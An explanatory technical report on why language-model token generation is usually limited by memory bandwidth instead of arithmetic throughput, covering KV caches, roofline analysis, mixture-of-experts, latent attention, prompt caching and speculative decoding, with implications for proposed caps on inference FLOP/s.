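# Memory bandwidth, arithmetic throughput and limits on the speed of language-model inference

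## What does a chip do when a language model answers?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Everything the model learned in training is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are usually billions of numbers. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Most inference happens in data centers, on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips.

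During inference, the chip fetches numbers from memory and multiplies and adds them. Each of these tasks has its own top speed, so a chip can be very fast at arithmetic and still spend most of its time waiting for data.

This matters for AI policy because some people want to limit how fast models may run. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, Princeton University, 2026) argues that the risk from an AI depends on how fast it acts as well as how intelligent it is, so slowing the hardware slows the threat and gives people time to investigate. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises a concern about rules that cover only models above some amount of training computation. A model below that threshold might become as powerful as those above it if someone uses enough extra computation to run it. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*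 proposes capping inference at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per second. This cap restricts arithmetic but not memory, which leaves open whether it would slow the model down.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone pastes in a contract and asks for a summary. The model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, a phase called prefill. Nothing appears on the screen until prefill ends, so it determines what engineers call the time to first token, as the computing magazine ACM Queue explains.

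The model writes its answer in the next phase, called decode. The chip can't work on many tokens of the answer at once, because each token depends on the one before it. The online book *Framing LLM Inference* describes decode as a loop. The chip runs one new token through the model, which requires reading the stored results for the earlier tokens and all the active weights, meaning those the model uses for that token (some models use only part of their weights each time). The model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, the chip stores a few new intermediate results, and the loop repeats until the model produces a stop token or hits a length limit. A 500-token summary takes about 500 passes through the loop.

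The stored results are called the KV cache. Attention is the part of the model that relates each new token to the earlier ones. For every token, each layer computes "keys" and "values", lists of numbers that attention will need for later tokens. These lists don't change, so the chip keeps them in memory instead of recomputing them at each step. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares the cache to a private notebook for each sequence. The cache grows by one entry per token, and the chip rereads all of it at every decode step.

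How big does the notebook get? Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the formula:

KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the chip stores both keys and values. The heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Meta's Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, its cache takes 327,680 bytes per token. A sequence of 128,000 tokens needs 42 gigabytes (GB) of cache, on top of 140 GB for the weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives a cache of only 1.3 GB for the same model at around 4,000 tokens. So in a short chat with a single user, nearly everything the chip reads is weights, and the cache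 starts to matter when the text gets long.

In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured both phases on Nvidia's A100 GPUs. Prefill kept the computing units much busier, while decode used much more of the memory bandwidth. They also timed the phases for a model with 7 billion weights and an answer fixed at 128 tokens. Decode took most of the time with short prompts, but prefill overtook it once the prompt reached about 2,000 tokens. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it replies would spend far longer in decode. Operators often run the two phases on different servers, according to Ma and Patterson (2026) in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*.

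### Arithmetic, memory and number formats

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does per second. People write "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either, so the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* argues for using "FLOP" and "FLOP/s" instead. Training thresholds are usually set in FLOP, while limits on how fast a chip may run are set in FLOP/s.

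Passing one token through a model takes about two FLOP per weight, one to multiply and one to add, so Llama-3-70B needs roughly 140 billion FLOP per token. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center GPU, has a theoretical peak of 989.5 trillion FLOP/s in the common 16-bit format. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that H100s usually achieve 80–85% of that peak. Nvidia's specification sheet lists a peak twice as high, which the chip can reach only when the data contain zeros in a particular regular pattern.

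Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its main memory and its processor. In most data-center AI chips, the main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of vertical stacks of DRAM, the ordinary kind of computer memory, right beside the processor. According to Ma and Patterson's overview, a stack of the first HBM generation in 2013 delivered 128 GB per second, and a stack of HBM4, new in 2026, delivers 2,048 GB per second. The H100 has five stacks of an intermediate generation, with a total bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second. According to *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research institute imec, 8 TB per second is equivalent to about 11,000 CD-ROMs every second.

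The processor also has some memory of its own, the on-chip cache, which is much faster than HBM but far too small to hold the whole model. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the figures for Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model. One of its 80 layers takes up 1.75 GB, and a GPU's L2 cache (the largest on-chip cache) holds 50 MB, so it would take 35 GPUs to fit a single layer. A chip working alone therefore has to fetch practically all the weights from HBM again for every decode step. Cerebras and Groq built chips with large amounts of on-chip memory to avoid this, but Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew that memory and that both companies had to add external DRAM.

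How many bytes the chip must fetch also depends on the number format. BF16, the 16-bit format behind the figures above, takes 2 bytes per number, FP8 takes 1 byte and INT4 takes half a byte. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model therefore shrink from 140 GB in BF16 to 70 GB in FP8 and 35 GB in INT4. Engineers accept some loss of precision for this saving, and Patel and Singh describe methods that store weights in three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. Arithmetic often gets faster too, so a FLOP/s figure is hard to interpret without its format. Google's TPU v5e, for example, does 197 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 394 trillion in the 1-byte format INT8.

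### One user's speed and everybody's speed

A chip rarely serves only one user at a time. The weights are the same for everybody, so the chip can read them once and use them to advance many sequences by one token each. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* likens this to filling many orders with one trip to a warehouse. This is called batching, and the number of sequences in one decode step is the batch size. Batching doesn't reduce the KV cache reads per sequence, because each sequence has its own cache.

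When a chip batches requests, its speed can be measured per user or in total. Single-stream speed is the number of tokens per second that one user receives, and aggregate throughput is the number that the chip produces for all users together. An engineer's web page, *Inference Arithmetic*, gives an example with 64 users. In each decode step, the hardware reads 69.3 GB of weights and 16.1 GB of KV caches at 6.7 TB per second, which takes 12.75 milliseconds. Each user gets about 78 tokens per second during decode, and all 64 together get 4,255 tokens per second when the time for prefill is included. By the same arithmetic, a user alone on the hardware would get about 96 tokens per second, so serving 64 people at once reduces each user's speed by less than a fifth. These figures are theoretical ceilings, and according to the same page, real systems reach 20–50% of the theoretical peak throughput.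 Measurements also show the trade-off. When Wang and colleagues raised the batch size, throughput rose by smaller and smaller amounts, and the average delay per token grew.

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, and it can't begin a step before it has finished the previous one. How fast it acts therefore depends on single-stream speed, plus any time it spends waiting for other programs. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* makes this point against people who compare a chip's billions of clock cycles per second with the human brain. The model in its example generated only 50 tokens per second in sequence. Aggregate throughput determines how many agents can run at once, so a measure that halved it could leave half as many agents, each as fast as before.

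### The roofline model

To find out which of the chip's two jobs holds it up, engineers use a simple model that Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, published for ordinary multicore processors, long before anyone served chatbots. A chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time. The job that takes longer therefore sets the pace:

step time ≥ the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ FLOP/s)

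This is a lower bound. If the chip could not overlap the two jobs at all, the step would take the sum of the two times. How To Scale Your Model notes that this sum is at most double the larger time. For decode with short texts on a single chip, Erdil takes the bytes to be the size of the weights and the operations to be 2 × parameters × batch size.

A task's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs divided by the number of bytes it moves, in FLOP per byte. A chip's ridge point is its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth, in the same unit. A task with an intensity below the ridge point is memory-bound, meaning the computing units sit idle part of the time and only more bandwidth would speed it up. A task above the ridge point is compute-bound, so the chip's peak FLOP/s limits its speed. The H100's ridge point is 989.5 trillion FLOP/s divided by 3.35 trillion bytes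 per second, or about 295 FLOP per byte. A graph of attainable FLOP/s against intensity is called a "roofline" because the bandwidth limit slopes up to meet the flat line of the arithmetic limit.

Williams and colleagues used the term "operational intensity" because "arithmetic intensity" then referred to traffic between the processor and its cache, and they wanted to count only traffic to and from main memory. Today people mostly use "arithmetic intensity" to mean operational intensity. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of slides from a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, uses the term this way and calls the ridge point "machine balance".

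AMD replaced a two-core Opteron processor with a four-core one that had slightly more than four times the arithmetic throughput but used the same memory channels. The ridge point moved from about 1 to 4.4. Williams and colleagues observed in 2009 that a program needed an intensity above 1 to gain anything from the upgrade.

Suppose an imaginary chip has 200 trillion FLOP/s and 2 TB per second of bandwidth, so its ridge point is 100. It runs a model with 10 billion weights in BF16, which take up 20 GB. The example omits the KV cache to keep the numbers round. Reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds (ms), however much arithmetic the chip does with them. The last column of the table shows the effect of cutting the chip's arithmetic throughput to a tenth, 20 trillion FLOP/s, without changing the memory.

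| Work | FLOP per byte | Arithmetic time | Memory time | Step time | Step time after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 1,000-token prompt | 1,000 | 100 ms | 10 ms | 100 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Decode, batch size 1 | 1 | 0.1 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Decode, batch size 10 | 10 | 1 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Decode, batch size 100 | 100 | 10 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms | 100 ms |

Before the cut, each user gets 100 tokens per second at any of these batch sizes, while total throughput rises with batch size from 100 to 10,000 tokens per second. After the cut, the prompt takes ten times as long to read, but decoding for a single user is as fast as before. A task's arithmetic headroom is the factor by which FLOP/s could fall before the task slows down. For decoding, it is 100 with one sequence, 10 with ten, and 1 with a hundred, which means there is no headroom left.

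## Why does memory bandwidth usually set the speed of token generation?

During decode, the chip does few operations on each byte it reads. With B sequences in the batch, it does 2B operations for every weight. A BF16 weight takes up 2 bytes, so the arithmetic intensity is B FLOPs per byte, which is 1 for a single user and 64 for a batch of 64. The H100's ridge point is about 295 FLOPs per byte, so if the chip read only weights, decode would stay memory-bound until the batch reached about 295 sequences.

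Switching to a smaller number format doesn't necessarily change this. FP8 weights take half the bytes, which doubles the intensity, but the H100 also does FP8 arithmetic twice as fast. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) puts the chip's FP8 ridge point at about 590, so the threshold is still about 295 sequences. It drops to about 148 if the chip reads 8-bit weights but calculates in BF16.

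At large batch sizes, the KV caches limit the arithmetic intensity, because doubling the batch doubles the cache reads along with the arithmetic. In attention, the chip computes lists of numbers called queries from the new token and compares them with the stored keys to work out how much each earlier token matters. In many models, several query heads share one key-value head. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each one, so every 2-byte number from the cache is used in four multiplications and four additions, which is 4 FLOP per byte at any batch size. As Patel and Singh point out, attention during generation therefore stays memory-bound however many sequences the chip batches.

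Putting weights and caches together gives the intensity of a whole decode step:

intensity = B × F ÷ (W + B × K)

W is the size of the weights in bytes, K is the size of one sequence's cache in bytes, and F is the number of operations per token. With a small batch, W makes up most of the bytes, and the intensity rises almost in proportion to the batch size B. With a very large batch, the caches make up most of the bytes, and the intensity levels off at F ÷ K. If F ÷ K is below the chip's ridge point, no batch is large enough to make decode compute-bound. Prefill, latent attention (which compresses the cache) and speculative decoding (which checks several drafted tokens at once) can be exceptions because they do more operations per byte.

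### Llama-3.1-8B on an H100

Chen (2026) gives the sizes for Llama-3.1-8B in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*. The weights take up 16.06 GB in BF16. The model has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, so the cache for 2,048 tokens of context takes up 0.268 GB. To produce one token for one user, an H100 has to read both, 16.33 GB in all, which takes about 4.9 ms at 3.35 TB per second.

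The arithmetic takes far less time. Two operations for each of 8.03 billion weights make 16.06 billion, and attention over 2,048 tokens adds about 1.07 billion. At its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chip gets through all of them in 0.017 ms. The arithmetic headroom is the ratio of the two times:

headroom = memory time ÷ arithmetic time = ridge point ÷ intensity

Here it is about 280. The table repeats the calculation for larger batches.

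| Batch size | Bytes read | Memory time | Arithmetic time | FLOP per byte | Headroom | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 GB | 4.9 ms | 0.017 ms | 1.05 | 280 | 205 | 205 |
| 8 | 18.2 GB | 5.4 ms | 0.14 ms | 7.5 | 39 | 184 | 1,470 |
| 64 | 33.2 GB | 9.9 ms | 1.1 ms | 33 | 9 | 101 | 6,450 |
| 238 | 79.9 GB | 23.9 ms | 4.1 ms | 51 | 5.8 | 42 | 9,970 |

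The largest batch that would fit in the H100's 80 GB of memory is 238, if the software needed no space for anything else. At that size the headroom is still 5.8. As the batch grows without limit, arithmetic intensity approaches 64 FLOP per byte, far below the ridge point of 295, so no batch size makes decoding compute-bound at this context length. Halving the memory bandwidth, however, would double the step time in every row.

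A longer context lowers the ceiling, because the cache grows while the arithmetic on the weights stays the same. At 8,192 tokens, the ceiling for Llama-3.1-8B is about 19 FLOP per byte. It exceeds the H100's ridge point only when the context is shorter than about 420 tokens, as it might be in a brief chat.

*Wavefront Decoding* (Ha and Kim, 2026) derives ceilings of the same kind for looped language models, which run each token through the same block of layers several times. At 1,024 tokens of context, the ceilings are 13.3 FLOP per byte for Ouro-2.6B and 37.6 for Huginn-3.5B. At 8,192 tokens, they fall to 2.5 and 5.6. The ridge point is much higher, at 202 for Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card, and 292 for its B200, a data-center GPU newer than the H100. Looping multiplies the arithmetic per token but doesn't make these models compute-bound, because it multiplies the memory traffic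 too. The chip has to read the weights again on every pass through the block, and each pass normally has its own KV cache.

### How close real software gets

All of these times are ideal bounds, which assume full rated speeds and perfect overlap.

Chen compared the memory bound with measured speeds for three models on four Nvidia GPUs, generating one sequence at a time with the general-purpose library PyTorch. On an H100, Llama-3.1-8B with 2,048 tokens of context reached only 30% of the bound, taking about 16 ms per token instead of 4.9 ms. The same model reached 78% on an L4, a much cheaper GPU with less than a tenth of the bandwidth.

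The faster chip, the H100, seems to do so much worse partly because it is idle between kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs in a long series to execute a model. The computer's main processor has to launch each kernel. Chen estimates that a launch takes about as long on either GPU, but the H100 finishes each kernel before the next one is ready. Chen tested this explanation with CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the series once and replays it without separate launches. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size, the step time fell from 14.83 to 11.78 ms on the H100, but only from 64.48 to 62.50 ms on the L4. The test supports the explanation, but launches can't account for the whole gap, because the H100 still reached less than 40% of the bound with CUDA Graphs.

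Ha and Kim saw a similar split on the RTX A6000. Huginn reached 74% of its memory bound, while Ouro, which launches many short kernels, reached 18% and left the GPU idle 65% of the time. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip for decode, reports that an H100 used 32% of its peak bandwidth when several chips shared a model. In its tests, the H100 reached full bandwidth only when a kernel had more than about 1 GB to process, and a typical matrix in a language model is much smaller.

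Software built for serving models can do much better. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, ran Llama-3-8B, which has the same dimensions as Llama-3.1-8B, in the serving program vLLM. Their H100 NVL, a version of the chip with 3.9 TB per second of bandwidth, took 5.50 ms per token for one sequence with 8,190 tokens of context. The ideal time is about 4.4 ms, so this setup reached about 80% of the ideal speed. The ideal figures are therefore a fair guide to the speed of well-tuned software, though a poor one for plain PyTorch on a fast chip. More FLOP/s wouldn't help much in either case, because neither memory reads nor launch delays depend on how fast the chip multiplies.

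The assumption of perfect overlap matters more for large batches. Chips mostly run attention and the multiplications by weights one after the other. At batch size 64, the weight multiplications in the Llama example have a headroom of only 4.6 on their own, while attention has about 74. If the chip can't do the arithmetic for one while it reads memory for the other, cutting FLOP/s would start to slow the step at a factor of 4.6 instead of 9. According to Liu, the chip also has little to overlap when it processes a single sequence, because each layer needs the output of the layer before it.

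### Mixture-of-experts models

Llama-3.1-8B is a dense model, so it uses all its weights for every token. Many newer models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and the feed-forward part normally holds most of the weights. An MoE model splits the feed-forward part into many separate "experts", and a small component called the router picks only a few of them to process each token.

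For one user, activating only some of the weights for each token reduces both arithmetic and memory reads. Patel and Singh list the MoE model Mixtral 8×7B with 46.7 billion weights, of which 12.9 billion are active for any one token. In a 2-byte format, the chip reads about 26 GB per token instead of 93 GB. It also does proportionally less arithmetic, so the arithmetic intensity stays at about 1 FLOP per byte and decode remains just as memory-bound.

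With a batch, the two savings come apart. The arithmetic still follows the experts that each token uses, but the bytes follow every expert that any token in the batch uses. Suppose a layer has E experts and the router picks k of them per token, with all experts equally likely. A token skips a given expert with probability 1 − k/E, and all B tokens skip it with probability (1 − k/E)^B. The share of experts that the chip has to read is therefore, on average:

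1 − (1 − k/E)^B

Liu works this out for a layer with 256 experts, 8 of them active per token. A single token uses about 3% of the experts, and a batch of 64 uses about 87%. The batch requires 64 times as much expert arithmetic as one token but 28 times as many expert weight reads, so arithmetic intensity rises only 2.3-fold. Each expert in use processes an average of 2.3 tokens, whereas a dense model would apply every weight to all 64.

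Once the batch is large enough to use nearly all the experts, the intensity of the expert layers in BF16 is roughly B × k/E. With 256 experts (E) and 8 active per token (k), reaching the H100's ridge point would take a batch of about 9,400 sequences, compared with 295 for dense weights. Erdil derives the same formula for the number of experts used and notes that the chip reads nearly all the parameters once the batch is much larger than E/k.

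Real routers don't distribute tokens evenly across experts, so a batch tends to activate fewer experts than the formula predicts. According to measurements in *SlimWise* (2026), it therefore takes a larger batch to activate nearly all of them, but a large enough batch still does. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 activated 62% of the experts and a batch of 64 activated 95%.

*Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) measured the bytes read on hardware for one layer each of two MoE models, processing 2 to 8 tokens at a time. In all 70 runs, a kernel that loads each chosen expert once read within 2.5% of the predicted number of bytes. It is less certain that byte counts predict time. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) used byte counts alone to estimate the efficiency of passes that process several tokens of one sequence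 together, relative to a one-token pass. An efficiency of 1 would mean that the longer pass takes no extra time. The estimates were too low by 0.06 for Mixtral and by 0.37 for Qwen3-235B. Byte counts seem to be only a rough guide to speed for models with small experts, such as Qwen3-235B.

### Measurements of tensor-core use

On Nvidia's GPUs, units called tensor cores do most of the matrix arithmetic. If decode is memory-bound, they should be idle most of the time, and profiling software can check this by reading counters built into the chip. According to Liu's formula, the share of peak FLOP/s in use divided by the share of peak bandwidth in use equals the intensity divided by the ridge point. In the Llama example at batch size 64, that is 33 ÷ 295, so a chip that used all its bandwidth would use about 11% of its peak FLOP/s. Low tensor-core use during decode is therefore normal and doesn't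 mean the software is faulty.

In experiments on A100 GPUs, Wang and colleagues found that the arithmetic intensity of the feed-forward kernels dropped from about 95 FLOP per byte in prefill to about 8 in decode. Busy arithmetic units accounted for about 37% of the stalls in the main matrix multiplications in prefill but only 3–4% in decode, where waiting for memory became the main cause. However, two of the matrix multiplications in each layer mostly waited for earlier instructions to finish, so more bandwidth alone might not have sped them up much.

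*SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo et al., 2026) profiled Mistral-7B, a dense model, in vLLM. Across all batch sizes and text lengths tested, average tensor-core activity during decode stayed below 30%, while memory reads used close to 80% of the bandwidth, with peaks near 100%. In separate measurements of the attention kernel, bandwidth use rose from 28% to 92% as batch size increased from 4 to 258, but arithmetic intensity stayed close to 4 FLOP per byte. This is the expected value because Mistral-7B, like Llama-3.1-8B, has four query heads for each key-value head. The kernel never reached 6 trillion FLOP/s on a chip rated at 989 trillion. Above a batch size of about 64, attention took more time than the feed-forward part, and total throughput levelled off.

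Their chip was an unusual version of the H100 with only 1.62 TB per second of bandwidth, so its ridge point is about 610. A standard H100 would reach the memory limit later and keep its tensor cores somewhat busier.

In *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2026) profiled GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open MoE model, on an H100. Tensor-core use in an MoE layer stayed below 16% until each expert had enough tokens. Batching helps the model's remaining dense multiplications, but these took less than 5% of decode time at batch size 32. Attention and the experts took most of the time. Most of the team works for SK hynix, which makes HBM, and the paper proposes an accelerator built from memory stacks, so the team has a commercial interest in concluding that memory is the bottleneck. Still, the low tensor-core use is consistent with the expert formula and with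 other groups' measurements on dense models.

Siavashi and colleagues compared prefill and decode for Llama-3-8B and three Qwen3 models on an H100 NVL. In prefill, the dense matrix multiplications used 92% of the chip's compute throughput on average. In decode, with batch sizes from 1 to 8, they used 7.9% of the compute throughput and about 64% of the memory bandwidth. At batch size 32 and 8,190 tokens of context, the measured compute use for Llama-3-8B rose to 51.7%, so decode appeared to be getting closer to compute-bound.

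Much of that reading comes from operations on padding. In BF16, the tensor-core instruction that these kernels use processes 64 rows at a time, and each sequence in decode fills one row. The remaining rows are zeros, but the counter includes the operations on them. Zeros fill half of the rows with 32 sequences and 63 of the 64 rows with one sequence. Siavashi and colleagues calculate that one Llama-3-8B kernel at batch size 1 appeared to use 6.9% of the chip's compute throughput but did useful work at only 0.11% of the peak.

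Padding also reduces arithmetic headroom, because the tensor cores spend time processing the zeros. The headroom of 280 for a single user counts only useful operations. An average reading of 7.9% suggests that the tensor cores in these tests could have been roughly 12 times slower before they limited the speed of the dense multiplications. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found less padding on Nvidia's H200, which has a ridge point of about 206. The kernels in its tests padded a single sequence to a width of 8, so they ran at about 8 FLOP per byte instead of 1, which leaves a headroom of about 26. The H200 and the H100 have the same processor design, so the amount of padding seems to depend on the software as well as the chip.

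## When is something other than memory bandwidth the limit?

Arithmetic throughput limits the speed of prefill. When a chip reads a prompt of n tokens, it uses each weight n times, so with BF16 weights the arithmetic intensity is roughly n FLOP per byte. This exceeds the H100's ridge point for any prompt longer than about 300 tokens. For a 20,000-token prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, the multiplications by weights take about 320 trillion operations, and attention adds about 105 trillion because the model compares every token with all the earlier ones. Even at its peak rate, an H100 needs about 0.43 seconds for this arithmetic, but it needs only about 5 ms to read the weights. Halving the chip's FLOP/s would roughly double the user's wait for the first token.

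### Agents and prompt caching

An agent calls the model again after each tool use, such as running a program or opening a file, and each call contains the whole conversation so far. According to *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026), public records of coding agents show a median of 42 calls per session, with about 350 new tokens per call and a final length of 16,000 to 40,000 tokens. *CacheWise* (2026) reports that coding agents would have about 21 times as many prefill tokens per decode token as chatbots if the chip had to reprocess the whole conversation at each call.

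Prompt caching avoids most of this work. The server keeps the KV cache after it answers a request. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the server reuses the cache and runs prefill only on the new tokens at the end. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* tested this with Qwen3-8B on AMD's MI300X GPU. For a call with 21,600 tokens of context, prefill took about 2 seconds without a cached prefix and 0.15 seconds with one.

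*Silent and Costly* (2026) reports that cached input costs about a tenth of the normal price and that caching reduces delay by up to 80%. The reduction in delay can be much smaller on commercial services. On long agent tasks, *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching shortened the time to first token by 22.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.9% for GPT-4o. That time presumably includes network and queueing delays, which caching doesn't shorten.

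*TraceLab* (2026) collected real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, in which 95.7% of prompt tokens came from the cache. The share fell to 84.4% for calls that followed a user message, because providers delete idle caches. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from the same data that the cached share averaged 96% when less than a minute had passed since the previous call and 17% after more than an hour.

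The totals in *TokTier* imply an average of about 6,550 uncached input tokens and 520 output tokens per call. The median call has fewer than 900 uncached tokens, so a minority of large rereads pulls the average up. Suppose a chip reads 10,000 tokens per second and writes 100, both within the ranges measured on the MI300X. The average call then takes 0.7 seconds of prefill and 5.2 seconds of decode. If the chip had a tenth of the arithmetic throughput and decode stayed memory-bound, prefill would take 6.6 seconds and the whole call would take twice as long. Without caching, the chip would have to read about 154,000 tokens per call, and the same cut in throughput would make the call almost eight times as long.

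Other agent workloads have less prefill left after caching. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the total input was 54 to 560 times as long as the output on average, but the newly added input was only 1.5 to 7.3 times as long. An arithmetic limit would slow these agents less than the example suggests.

### Large batches with short contexts

Decode can also become compute-bound, but only under unusual conditions. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Efficient LLM Inference* using LIMINAL, a model of ideal decode speed they developed at Nvidia. LIMINAL adds "exposed latency", mainly the time chips spend synchronizing with each other, to the roofline's step time. The team applied it to Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-405B and DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model with 671 billion weights. They varied the context from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens and raised the batch size until memory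 was full. The chips were hypothetical, with a baseline of 2.25 quadrillion FLOP/s and 4 TB per second.

At low batch sizes, the chips used 1% or less of their tensor throughput. Even with 32 sequences, arithmetic intensity was only about 42 FLOP per byte for Llama-3-405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3. Arithmetic became the limit in a few cases. With a large batch and a short context, DeepSeek-V3 was compute-bound on all three designs that used DRAM, including the baseline. The baseline's ridge point was about 560 FLOP per byte, and the other two designs had much faster memory, which lowered theirs to about 125 and 75.

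An MoE model needs a batch of thousands of sequences to become compute-bound. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) points out that operators can reach this by spreading the experts over many chips and pooling all the sequences. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design as DeepSeek-V3, needs about 9,000 sequences for its expert layers to reach the ridge point of Nvidia's B200. Spread over 32 GPUs, that is about 281 sequences per GPU. At 4,096 tokens per sequence, their caches would fit, taking up about 81 GB of each GPU's 192 GB.

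### Latent attention

So many sequences fit because DeepSeek's models compress the KV cache with a technique called multi-head latent attention (MLA). For each token, every layer of DeepSeek-R1 stores one list of 576 numbers, which all 128 attention heads share. The cache takes about 70,000 bytes per token, roughly a fifth of what Llama-3-70B uses, although DeepSeek-R1 has nearly ten times as many weights. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes a cache of this type in the newer model GLM-5.2.

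MLA also raises arithmetic intensity. The obvious way to use the compressed cache is to expand it into separate keys and values for each head at every step. Comparing the query with the expanded keys takes only about 1 FLOP per byte. But the order of the multiplications can change without changing the result:

query × (cache × expansion matrix)ᵀ = (query × expansion matrixᵀ) × cacheᵀ

The chip can therefore apply the matrix to the new token's query instead of to the cache for every earlier token. All 128 heads then work directly on the same compressed numbers, so each byte from memory gets used many times. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* puts the resulting intensity at about 100 FLOP per byte, or 200 with FlashMLA, a program that loads the cache once for both halves of the attention calculation. But Erdil notes that applying the matrix to the query makes attention take four times as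 many operations, because each head works with lists of 512 numbers instead of 128.

An intensity of 200 is close to the ridge points of current GPUs, such as the H200's 206. *AMLA* (2025) describes MLA decode as typically compute-bound, and Erdil expects arithmetic to be the limit for models that use MLA in long contexts, where most of the work is attention. But Liu finds that a whole decode step is memory-bound for a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, even on Nvidia's H20, which has far less arithmetic throughput than an H100.

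These findings are compatible because attention is only one part of the step. The table breaks down Liu's ideal times for 64 sequences of 8,192 tokens on 16 H20s, with each chip computing attention for its own share of the sequences.

| Part of the decode step | Memory time | Arithmetic time |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over the cache | 0.6 ms | 2.0 ms |
| Multiplications by weights | 14.7 ms | 1.0 ms |
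| Whole step | 15.3 ms | 3.0 ms |

Attention is compute-bound here, but the chips spend most of the step reading weights. If attention overlapped perfectly with those reads, halving FLOP/s wouldn't slow the step. If the chips finished attention before they started reading weights, halving FLOP/s would lengthen the step from 16.7 to 18.7 ms (12%).

As the batch grows, the caches and the arithmetic grow with it, while the weights stay about the same size. By Liu's figures, arithmetic would take longer than memory reads above roughly 390 sequences, and the 16 chips have room for 644. A model with latent attention can therefore become compute-bound on a chip with weak arithmetic, at a batch size that an operator might use.

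### Speculative decoding

If decode leaves the arithmetic units idle, engineers can use them to produce more than one token per step. Speculative decoding does this as follows:

1. A cheap method drafts the next few tokens. It might be a small language model, an extra layer attached to the main model, or a search for repeated phrases in the text so far.
2. The main model processes all the drafted tokens in one pass and computes its own probabilities at each position.
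3. The software accepts drafted tokens from left to right until one fails a test against those probabilities. It replaces the failed token with one from the main model and discards the rest of the draft.
4. If every drafted token passes, the main model's pass supplies one further token for free. Then the cycle starts again.

The test preserves the main model's output probabilities, so in theory the user gets the same quality of text. The speed comes from reading the weights once for several tokens. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, give the standard formula for the expected speedup:

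speedup = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹) ÷ ((1 − α) × (kc + 1))

Here α is the chance that the main model accepts a drafted token, k is the number of drafted tokens, and c is the time to draft one token as a fraction of a main-model pass. With α = 0.8, k = 3 and c = 0.05, the speedup is about 2.6. The formula assumes that checking four positions takes no longer than generating one token, which is true only while decode is memory-bound.

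Measured gains shrink as the batch grows and uses up the spare arithmetic capacity. The table compares the results of Liu, Yu and colleagues with those in *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* (2026), *Margins, Not Windows* (2026) and Wang, Miao and colleagues' study of coding agents in *AgentSpec* (2026). All four studies tested versions of EAGLE, which attaches a small trained drafting layer to the main model. The three Llama tests used grade-school math problems.

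| Source | Model | Speedup, one sequence | Speedup, larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73× | 1.21× at 128 |
| *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* | Llama-3.1 | 2.05× | 1.12× at 16 |
| *Margins, Not Windows* | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93× | 1.14× at 16 |
| Wang, Miao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | over 2.5× | below 1× above 32 |

Draft length probably explains some of the differences. Liu, Yu and colleagues drafted only three tokens at a time in the test shown here. When they checked 21 drafted tokens arranged as a tree of alternatives, Qwen3-8B ran 1.85 times as fast with one sequence as it did with plain decoding. By batch size 64, the tree was slower than plain decoding on every workload they tried. The model rejected more than 90% of the drafted tokens, and with a large batch the chip no longer had idle units to check them without slowing decoding.

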